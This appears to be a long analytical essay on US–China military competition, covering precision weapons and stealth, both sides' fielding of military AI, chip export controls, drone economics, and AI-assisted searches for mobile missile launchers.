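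All three parts have to work for the weapon to hit its target. If each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of a hit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. If jamming lets only one message in ten through the network, the chance drops to about 8 percent, even though the other two parts are as reliable as before. A state that cannot build such a system can still defeat one by attacking its weakest part.

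Stealth helps an aircraft get close enough to strike. Its shape deflects radar waves away from the receiver, and its coatings absorb some of the rest. Detection range varies with the fourth root of an aircraft's radar cross-section, the measure of how strongly it reflects radar, so the cross-section has to shrink enormously to shorten the range by much. A radar that detects an ordinary fighter at 200 kilometres would still detect one with a ten-thousandth of the cross-section at 20 kilometres.

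### From Vietnam to the Gulf War

American aircraft began dropping laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968, and in 1972 these bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived years of ordinary bombing. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published some of the theory behind stealth in 1962, and American engineers later used it to calculate the radar echoes of different shapes. Their F-117 stealth attack aircraft entered service in 1983.

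The United States was the first mover under the test used here because it integrated the technology first. Good evidence of this predates the Gulf War. The US Army rewrote its doctrine in 1982 around striking deep behind the enemy's front, and F-117 crews trained in secret for years.

The United States showed the system to the world in the 1991 war against Iraq. About 10 percent of American bombs and missiles were guided, but they did some 85 percent of the damage, according to figures in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (Overy, 2024), a historian's review of a book by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich. On those figures, a guided weapon did on average about 50 times as much damage as an unguided one. Part of the difference probably comes from targeting, since commanders had reason to save guided weapons for important targets. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the guided share had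 risen to 60 percent.

Iraq is a poor guide to how long the lead would last against China. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, compares early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth, and treats stealth as the long-lasting case. But Brow notes that the United States developed stealth to fight the Soviet Union and then used it mainly against much weaker states, against which an advantage lasts longer.

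### What China matched and what it offset

The United States benefited most clearly from its lead over China in March 1996, when China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan and President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China had no dependable way to find and hit them. Clinton might have sent the ships even if China had been able to sink them, but the decision would have been much riskier.

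China responded partly by copying American technology and partly by making American strengths harder to use. *On Optimism about New Military Technologies* describes how China adopted the same technologies for the narrower purpose of keeping American forces, especially carriers, far from its coast.

| Capability | United States | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | GPS, in wartime use by 1991 | BeiDou, regional in 2012, global in 2020 | Matched |
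| Stealth fighters | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | Partly matched |
| Control of distant seas | Large carrier force since the 1940s | First carrier in 2012, third in 2025 | Offset near China with the DF-21D anti-ship ballistic missile, from about 2010 |
| Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Banned by a treaty with Moscow, 1987 to 2019 | Built in large numbers from the 1990s | China ahead |

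Arms control explains much of the last row, because China was not a party to the treaty and could build a class of weapon that the two superpowers had given up. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had roughly 3,000 land-based missiles of less than intercontinental range. American officials also counted more than 350 Chinese reconnaissance satellites that year, about three times as many as in 2018. These satellites would direct missiles to ships at sea. China's navy had over 370 ships and submarines, compared with just under 300 for the US Navy, although American ships are larger on average.

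Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, according to the Pentagon's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). That range covers American bases in Japan and on Guam. The same report revealed that China has fielded an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead that can reach parts of the United States, as the naval scholar Andrew Erickson points out in The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. China also spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a consultancy's estimate in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

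About 19 years passed between the Gulf War and China's DF-21D, and 34 between the F-117 and China's J-20. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, similarly writes that the United States had a decisive edge over regional adversaries for more than two decades. Most of that time passed before China responded, and the five-year test counts only the years after the response. Near Taiwan, the advantage probably did not last five years after the response, at least not as the freedom of action that Clinton had in 1996. In stealth aircraft it probably did, since the United States was still ahead in 2022.

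China's side of this comparison is mostly equipment, and having equipment does not show that a military can use it as an integrated force. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and no country has ever hit a moving warship with a ballistic missile in combat. To judge whether Chinese forces are ready for battle, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, consulted American and Asian military officers who have dealt with those forces at sea, in the air and on land. The title is a phrase Chinese commentators use for the habits an army picks up in a long peace.

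### Why stolen designs were not enough

China drew heavily on foreign technology and expertise to develop stealth aircraft. Its hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, recruited former engineers from Western aerospace organisations, and assembled Russian fighters under licence.

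*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that all this saved China surprisingly little time or money. The J-20 took about 20 years to reach service, as long as the F-22. One estimate put its price at $100 to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22, but the J-20 was the weaker aircraft. Its small forward wings and exposed rear make it easier to detect. Its engines were not powerful enough for it to cruise above the speed of sound, and a more advanced engine exploded in a ground test in 2015.

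Complexity is part of the explanation. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The number of possible pairs rises from about 125,000 with 500 components to 45 billion with 300,000. Most of those pairs never interact, but the number of possible faults still grows much faster than the number of parts. Software grew from 1,000 lines of code in a 1958 fighter to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015. Tolerances are also very tight. For a single-engine fighter, even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

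Much of the necessary knowledge is also missing from the blueprints. Engineers acquire it by trial and error, and it is spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could take only a fraction of their knowledge. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States needed ten years and over $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. A study commissioned by the US Air Force in 2017 estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

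For contrast, Gilli and Gilli cite HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all others obsolete in 1906. Germany matched it within three to five years, even though Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, had resisted more capable ships and held back research on turbines. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells hit, compared with 2.3 percent of German shells.

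Two cases are little evidence for a claim about a whole century. The assessment of the J-20 also relies on its visible shape, anonymous sources, and a guess that its radar software must be poor because simpler flight software was causing problems. Most outside observers think China has since built several hundred J-20s and fitted the newer ones with Chinese engines. AI can now do much of the work of software engineering, which may have lowered the software barrier. Engines look like a more lasting obstacle. The Department of War reports that China was still seeking Russian engine technology for its combat aircraft and that Russia was reluctant to supply it.

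The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Gilli and Gilli argue that a state that wants the same abilities as the leader, such as air superiority far from home, has to build the same complex machines. They accept that countermeasures can cancel an innovation's advantage, and that some of China's, such as missiles, are comparatively cheap and simple. China mainly aimed to stop the United States from using those machines near Taiwan, which didn't require copying them.

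### Whether an early lead decides anything

Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory* (2023) argues that a few disruptive innovations determine the fates of great powers. The military that succeeds combines new weapons with original thinkers and a clear idea of how to fight. Precision warfare is the latest of these innovations, after the fast battleship, the German combination of tanks and aircraft, and the aircraft carrier.

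Overy doubts that the examples show so much. Rivals copy the innovation, and "the advantage evaporates". Britain's new battleships led to an indecisive battle at Jutland. Germany won quick victories with tanks and aircraft until the Allies adopted the same methods with far more of both. The American lead in precision weapons did not discourage China and Russia from challenging it, and Overy considers the lead now "slender at best".

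The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a short lead can decide a war fought during it. France fell in 1940 while Germany was ahead, and it was occupied for four years even though Germany later lost the war. The United States and China did not fight a war while the American lead was greatest, so against China the lead gave the United States influence in one or two crises and perhaps some deterrence that nobody can measure.

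Overy, who calls the American lead "slender", and Gilli and Gilli, who found the United States far ahead, can both be right. Gilli and Gilli compare one fighter with another, whereas Overy judges the overall balance, without any explicit measure. An American fighter may well be better than its Chinese counterpart and still be of little use if missiles have destroyed its runway.

### Drones and the next lead

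In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, argues that drones and AI will not give the United States a lead comparable to the one it gained from precision weapons and stealth. The essay begins with the 39-day war between the United States and Iran in early 2026. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, yet Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

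Scharre's main reason, which Horowitz also gave for short leads, is that the new technologies are commercial. Small drones grew out of a hobby market dominated by a Chinese company, DJI, and anyone can buy the parts. AI models spread quickly for similar reasons. American industry makes excellent weapons in small numbers but is bad at making cheap ones in large numbers. Ukraine produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Defending against drones is also expensive. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while the Iranian drone it shoots down costs about $35,000 or less. Scharre also agrees with Horowitz that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. He cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, which found that the average technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years.

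The case is convincing for today's cheap drones, although the comparison with Ukraine partly reflects the difference between a country fighting for survival and one that is not. It is less certain for future drones. Scharre expects swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves, and a swarm that works under jamming would be the kind of complex system that Gilli and Gilli think is hard to copy. They predicted in 2019 that autonomous vehicles would become nearly as complex as crewed aircraft. If they are right, the present levelling could be temporary.

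### A fear that grew without a crisis

There is little evidence that America's lead in precision weapons caused crises with China. The 1996 confrontation was about Taiwan's politics. The technology played a more direct part in May 1999, when an American stealth bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing and China suspended military talks, but neither side prepared for war.

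The American lead also changed how Chinese experts thought about their country's nuclear forces, though more slowly. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a long-standing fear that conventional weapons could threaten those forces. Zhang Yan, of China's National Defense University, wrote in 2018 that advances in guidance and networks since the Cold War had made such attacks possible. Another analyst argued in 2019 that the growing American ability to detect, track and attack missiles was weakening mutual vulnerability. An American president might order a conventional strike on missile bases more readily than a nuclear one. An attack meant for conventional missiles might also destroy nuclear ones by accident, because China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead.

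Some Chinese experts think the danger is exaggerated, at least for drones. Drones with conventional explosives do little damage to reinforced silos, and they would struggle to find mobile launchers or submarines. Even so, the fear is one of several reasons for China's nuclear countermeasures.

The fear built up over about three decades without peaking and then easing, so this does not look like a short unstable period. Arms building did increase, and its link to the technology is fairly strong, because China designed many of its missiles specifically to defeat American carriers and bases. But arms building has not come back down, so the near-term instability hypothesis is failing so far on arms racing.

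Crisis stability may be getting worse as the American lead shrinks. In 1996 China had few weapons that could hit American forces at a distance, and neither side would have gained much by shooting early. Today each could destroy some of the other's airfields, ships and satellites in the first hours of a war, and the side that fired first would probably lose fewer of its own. If so, the dangerous period began around 2010, when China fielded its response, rather than in 1991.

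## How fast the two armed forces are fielding AI

The United States and China both began putting modern AI into their armed forces in the late 2010s, so neither had the head start that the United States once had in precision weapons. In late 2026 the United States leads by months in the best AI models and by years in making the chips that train them. It also has much more combat experience, but the size of its lead in military use of AI is uncertain because outsiders know little about how well Chinese systems work.

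### The American plan

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. In one, elite units and technology companies work out swarm tactics together. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to help run battles from campaign planning down to individual strikes. The rest include combat simulation and turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".

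The deadlines may matter more than the projects. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses a request for its data has seven days to justify the refusal. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law.

The 30-day target matters because a lead in models is useful only once soldiers have the models. Roughly,

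lead in use = gap between the two countries' models + China's fielding delay − America's fielding delay.

Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and China's army takes four months to field a new Chinese model. If the Pentagon needs a year to approve an American model, its forces end up a month behind China's. If it needs one month, they end up ten months ahead.

Hegseth accepts that moving fast carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably a model does what people intend. His statement is fairly direct evidence for the near-term instability hypothesis, because a senior official is loosening safeguards in response to an AI race. But it is evidence of intent, and the effect on weapons and operations is harder to see.

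The plan also may not work as written. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts it as the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years. Its order to catalogue and share data repeats one from May 2021, which suggests that many offices never complied.

### What the United States has in service

The most important American AI system in service is probably the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office describes it as a platform that combines sensor data and detects objects in real time. American forces used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in early 2024. Emelia Probasco studied one Army headquarters in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). With Maven,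 about 20 people at the headquarters could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, since the 20 people were in exercises and the 2,000 were in a war.

Staff throughout the department can also use commercial chatbots through a service called GenAI.mil. It launched the month before the memorandum, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among its models. Three million people can now use the service, but access alone does not count as integration.

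The largest sums are for drones and other autonomous systems. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request includes $53.6 billion for them. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks this down as follows.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against them | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Autonomous systems that work together | 4.5 |
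| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Hegseth has also asked for about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. It is unclear how far the two sums overlap. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that in June two senior Republican senators doubted that the $350 billion package containing this money could pass. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if it failed, the department might cut expensive traditional weapons to protect the drones. That would test whether the department can change. The US Navy faced a similar choice over the X-47B drone and protected its piloted jets.

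The U.S. Army plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. That is far more drones than the 50,000 Scharre mentions, but 170,000 a year would still be only about 4 percent of Ukraine's annual output.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for new career specialities in each service, so that people who become good at robotics can stay in it. Horowitz's theory gives a reason to take these plans more seriously than another strategy document, because they would change who gets promoted. A memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start operating, and Congress still has to authorise it (*Internal Pentagon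 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as overlapping phases. Mechanisation gave it tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatisation connected them through networks. "Intelligentisation", the current goal, adds AI so that the PLA can understand a battle, decide and strike faster than an opponent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* notes that Chinese writers also expect opposing sides to try to influence how the other thinks.

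China tries to get civilian technology into its forces through "military-civil fusion", a policy of steering universities, laboratories and private firms towards defence needs. The best public evidence of how this works is a CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies and defence research institutes dominate the list, but many newer firms and universities also won contracts. The records exclude secret purchases and don't show whether units can use what the PLA bought.

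The PLA quickly became interested in DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model came close to the best American models in January 2025. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so an army can run and adapt the models on a closed network without sending data to the company. A PLA hospital was using R1 within a few months. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that it said could carry out combat support on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. These are developers' claims about prototypes, and although the speed is plausible, it does not show that the assessments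 are good.

Drone swarms are further along as demonstrations than as weapons. China paraded armed robotic "wolves" in Beijing in September 2025, and the Jiu Tian, a large drone meant to release many smaller ones in flight, first flew that December. Neither event showed that the machines can coordinate while an enemy is jamming them.

The dates of comparable systems don't show a consistent leader. American jets released a swarm of 103 small drones over California in October 2016, and a Chinese state company flew 119 in June 2017. The two countries are nearly tied on language models. The PLA was experimenting with DeepSeek before GenAI.mil opened, but some American units got smaller chatbots in 2024. The United States is clearly ahead in using AI for targeting in combat. Its Project Maven dates from 2017, and China has had no war in which to try such a system.

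### What each side sees as its own weakness

American officials mostly blame their own bureaucracy. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complain that the military buys new technology slowly and that its use of battlefield lessons in training and doctrine is "slow and incomplete". An earlier drone programme, Replicator, aimed to field thousands of systems by August 2025 but reportedly delivered hundreds. Hegseth's deadlines may also conflict with the law. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* points out that programme managers must meet them while following binding new rules from Congress.

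The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers enforcement the hardest problem, because an office can lose influence by sharing its data or accepting another office's security approval. It also warns that pooled data is a more valuable target for spies, and that the 30-day rule could make the armed forces depend on a few companies. Hegseth is making that dependence harder to manage by requiring contracts that permit "any lawful use", because the Pentagon could be left without one of the best models if the company that makes it insists on its own limits.

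Chinese experts worry more about technology and people. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found complaints about too little usable military data, inadequate sensors and networks, vulnerability to cyberattack, and a lack of testing standards. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) stresses integration as the key to China's intelligentisation goals. So the two countries seem to agree about what makes fielding AI difficult.

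For about a decade the PLA has criticised some of its officers for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions. This is partly why software that advises commanders is attractive, but an officer who cannot judge a situation will also struggle to notice when the advice is wrong. The PLA's organisation has also been unsettled. China created a Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 to handle space, cyber and information warfare, and dissolved it in April 2024.

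Each side's published complaints about being behind are an imperfect guide to how fast it is fielding AI. American officials have a budget to defend and Chinese researchers want funding, so both have reasons to exaggerate.

### The case for a short lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. With a seven-month lead, the leading models can manage tasks twice as hard if the difficulty of the tasks models can manage doubles every seven months, but four times as hard if it doubles every three and a half months.

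The gap is short because knowledge about AI spreads easily, as Horowitz expected. Researchers change employers and move between countries, and Chinese and American companies release open models that any military can download. Reuters found in 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had adapted an early version of Llama, from the American company Meta, into a military assistant called ChatBIT.

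Distillation makes copying easier still. A developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions, records its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This doesn't require the stronger model's weights or source code. Gilli and Gilli argued that the fighter designs China stole left out much of what the engineers knew. A model's answers, however, contain some of its skill.

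In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their own account, and neither has published evidence that would settle the question.

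The answer affects how long the lead could last. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could lengthen their lead by detecting and blocking it, and Chinese companies would find it hard to overtake a model they are learning from. If Chinese companies mostly rely on their own research, blocking distillation would slow them only a little.

### The case for a long lead: chips

Computing power is much harder to copy because the most advanced AI chips depend on a chain of specialised companies. Nvidia in the United States designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. These machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows very fine features. A country that loses access to any of these companies has to replace what that company supplies.

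Chang's 2021 dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, used data on these supply chains to forecast who would benefit from AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Chang concluded that if such weapons proved decisive, the United States would "almost certainly" exploit them better than China for at least ten years because of its control of advanced chips. China could divert chips from civilian industry or use older ones, but Chang expected both responses to fail for technical reasons.

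Five years later, the forecast about chips looks accurate. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and China still cannot make comparable chips in large numbers. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large computing clusters found about 75 percent of their capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China, although it covered only a fraction of the world's capacity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had yet to make a working chip. People close to the project thought it could realistically do so by 2030, which would roughly fit Chang's ten years.

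The prediction about workarounds has been less accurate. Huawei connects 384 of its chips, each weaker than Nvidia's, into a single machine. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that this machine has nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system but uses about four times as much electricity, which China has plenty of. However, much of the silicon in Huawei's chips reportedly came from TSMC through intermediaries, so the machine is poor evidence that China can build such systems without foreign chipmakers.

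American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, because the export rules covered shipments of chips but not remote use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. If that is right, chips are a serious constraint, and renting American ones helped keep the gap in models short. In early December Congress was considering even tighter controls.

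The weakest step in the forecast is the inference from an advantage in chips to an advantage in weapons. Steering a drone into a tank takes far fewer advanced chips than training a frontier model. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian drone that selects targets on its own, used a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese-made board. If Russia can get such parts under heavy sanctions, China can get enough for simple autonomous weapons. Control over chips would matter far more for a system that coordinates a whole battle, or for fleets of AI agents that design weapons and write military software. The American advantage is therefore likely to last longest in the military uses of AI that need the most computing power.

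### Electricity and the slow change of armies

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give a different reason to expect a long advantage. They argue that AI is more like electricity than like the aircraft carrier. AI and electricity are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefit only when people change other things around them. Ding and Dafoe expect such technologies to affect armed forces after a long delay, through many small applications and more productive factories. Armies that can draw on a broad civilian industry benefit most.

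Military electrification fits this description well. Armies got searchlights, telephones, radio and electric gun controls rather than the electric death rays that popular writers expected around 1900, and the leading armies did not use key applications widely until just before the First World War. The technology was often ready before armed forces were ready to use it. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

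Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military worked hard at electrification, training scientists, subsidising companies and testing equipment. In 1904 Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But it had no leading electrical firms and few electricians, and it depended on imported parts, which war cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, a Russian army with only a few dozen telephones and telegraph sets sent orders that the Germans could read, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

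Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia was simply backward in general. Submarines required a small group of specialists rather than broad industry, and Russia kept up much better in this area. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its main class of submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 during the war. The comparison helps isolate the effect of civilian industry, but it rests on only two countries and two technologies.

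This argument contradicts Horowitz's expectation that commercial technology will narrow military gaps. Horowitz is probably right about single products, such as a downloaded model or a small drone. Ding and Dafoe ask who can put AI into logistics, maintenance, intelligence and communications all at once, which takes many ordinary engineers. The United States has stronger AI companies and far more computing power, but China, unlike Russia in 1914, has a vast engineering workforce, a larger manufacturing sector than the United States, and more than twice its electricity generation. China also has the broad civilian base for small drones.

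The theory also counts against the first-mover hypothesis. Russia was the first to jam radios but gained little from it. If a broad industry decides the outcome, the country that has one may keep an advantage for decades, whether or not it moved first.

The comparison with electricity is least convincing on timing. Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, counting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s. But electrification required new wiring and redesigned factories, whereas a new model reaches users over existing networks. AI can also write much of the software needed to integrate it. The delay therefore seems likely to be shorter than electricity's, though neither difference removes the kind of resistance US Navy captains showed to radio.

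### Quantity, deception and reorganisation

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study, examines how armies should reorganise. It asks whether AI will favour large forces or better-equipped ones, the side that hides or the side that searches, central or local command, and attackers or defenders in computer networks.

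The analysis of quantity uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era. It gives a force a fighting strength of

*q* × *N*²,

where *q* is the quality of each unit and *N* the number of units. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, a summary of the study, gives the example of 300 superb autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, against 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 of them left.

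The team estimates that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would, so 950 of the drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. Earlier air forces that relied on numbers usually had to outspend their opponents.

The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy from the start. Real drones might lack the range to arrive together, lose contact under jamming, or be destroyed at their bases. The calculation shows that quality has to be extraordinarily high to make up for a threefold disadvantage in numbers, but not that cheap drones would win over the Taiwan Strait. If the team is right about the importance of numbers, China may benefit more than the United States, since it is better at making cheap electronics in large quantities.

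The team expects AI to help both the side hiding its forces and the side searching for them. It imagines "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an opponent's sensors. No known method for combining data from many sensors is fast in every case, so more computing power does not guarantee a clear picture. However, a good approximation might be enough to hit most real targets.

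The team expects less change in command. Even a brilliant AI at headquarters would lack information that front-line units have, so senior leaders will probably continue to set goals and let local commanders choose the means. In cyber operations, AI might eventually favour defenders by helping them write software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems themselves would be new targets for attackers.

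The study's main conclusion is that armed forces that add AI to their existing ways of fighting will lose to those that redesign themselves around it, and that the advantage may go to whichever side manages this transition better. The study calls its assessment preliminary, and it relies on models and historical cases because no two advanced militaries have fought each other with AI. However, the conclusion is consistent with Germany's success with tanks in 1940.

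The United States is so far budgeting for new weapons without giving up many old ones. The bill that the Senate Appropriations Committee drafted, summarized in its *Defense, 2027*, includes more money for drones and moves nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into regular funding. It also provides $11.1 billion to buy, upgrade and maintain F-35 fighters, and another $2.9 billion to develop them further.

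## AI that finds mobile missiles and submarines

AI that finds hidden nuclear weapons could affect whether a nuclear war starts, while more drones and faster targeting software could change the course of a conventional war over Taiwan. China's second-strike capability depends partly on hiding some of its missiles from the United States. AI could help find them because software is good at searching millions of images for a few objects.

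### How launchers and submarines hide

A road-mobile launcher is a very large lorry that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. Chinese launchers spend most of peacetime in garrisons that satellites can easily see. In a crisis they would drive to tunnels and launch sites scattered through the mountains, and an attacker would have to know where each one would be when a warhead arrived. A launcher that moves at speed *v* for a time *t* after the last sighting can be anywhere in a circle with an area of

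*A* = π(*vt*)².

Suppose a launcher averages 40 kilometres an hour. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press assume that satellites could pass over the roads every 24 minutes. A missile fired from the United States takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In those 54 minutes the launcher could travel up to 36 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 4,100 square kilometres. If the attacker watches the roads more often and fires from a submarine near the Chinese coast, the delay might fall to 15 minutes and the circle to about 310 square kilometres. Shortening the delay to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth, though the reduction is smaller for a launcher that has to stay on roads.

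Submarines move more slowly than mobile missile launchers but have far more space to hide in. Seawater absorbs radar waves almost at once and most light within a couple of hundred metres, so forces searching for submarines mainly listen for them.

### What AI adds to the search

American satellites and other sensors collect more data than human analysts can examine, as Benjamin Chang explained in *Benjamin Chang*, an MIT profile from when he was a doctoral student. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, can scan satellite images for anything that looks like a launcher. Other programs can compare a suspicious shape with radar, heat readings and intercepted radio signals, or use past exercises to predict which roads and tunnels a unit will choose. These programs save time, which shrinks the area a launcher could have reached since it was last seen.

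False alarms are a serious problem. If satellites photograph a million lorries and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher, it will report 1,000 false targets alongside 100 real ones. A second sensor that makes independent mistakes at the same rate would cut the false targets to about one. But if each sensor recognises 95 percent of real launchers, only about 90 percent will pass both checks, so the attacker would waste fewer warheads but miss more launchers.

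Continuous tracking of a large, dispersed missile force is still a projection, and the capabilities either country has demonstrated in public are modest. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that a Chinese radar satellite 35,800 kilometres above the Earth had tracked a moving oil tanker. The tanker was about 340 metres long and on open water, while a mobile missile launcher is roughly 20 metres long and can park under trees. The United States plans a constellation of radar satellites but will not launch the first until 2028.

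The closest recent wartime test came in June 2025, when Israel hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes Israel's success to years of intelligence work, drones smuggled into Iran, and precision weapons. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves and only tens in later ones. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of the Iranian force. That was a major military success, but the same result would be disastrous for a country trying to prevent nuclear retaliation, because most of the launchers survived.

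### Chang's simulated strike

The 2021 dissertation in which Chang forecast the importance of AI chips also contains a Python simulation of nuclear war between the United States and China. The simulation focuses on tracking mobile launchers on land. Its main measure is the "effective counterforce area", the amount of ground American nuclear weapons would have to devastate for a "splendid" first strike, one that leaves China unable to retaliate.

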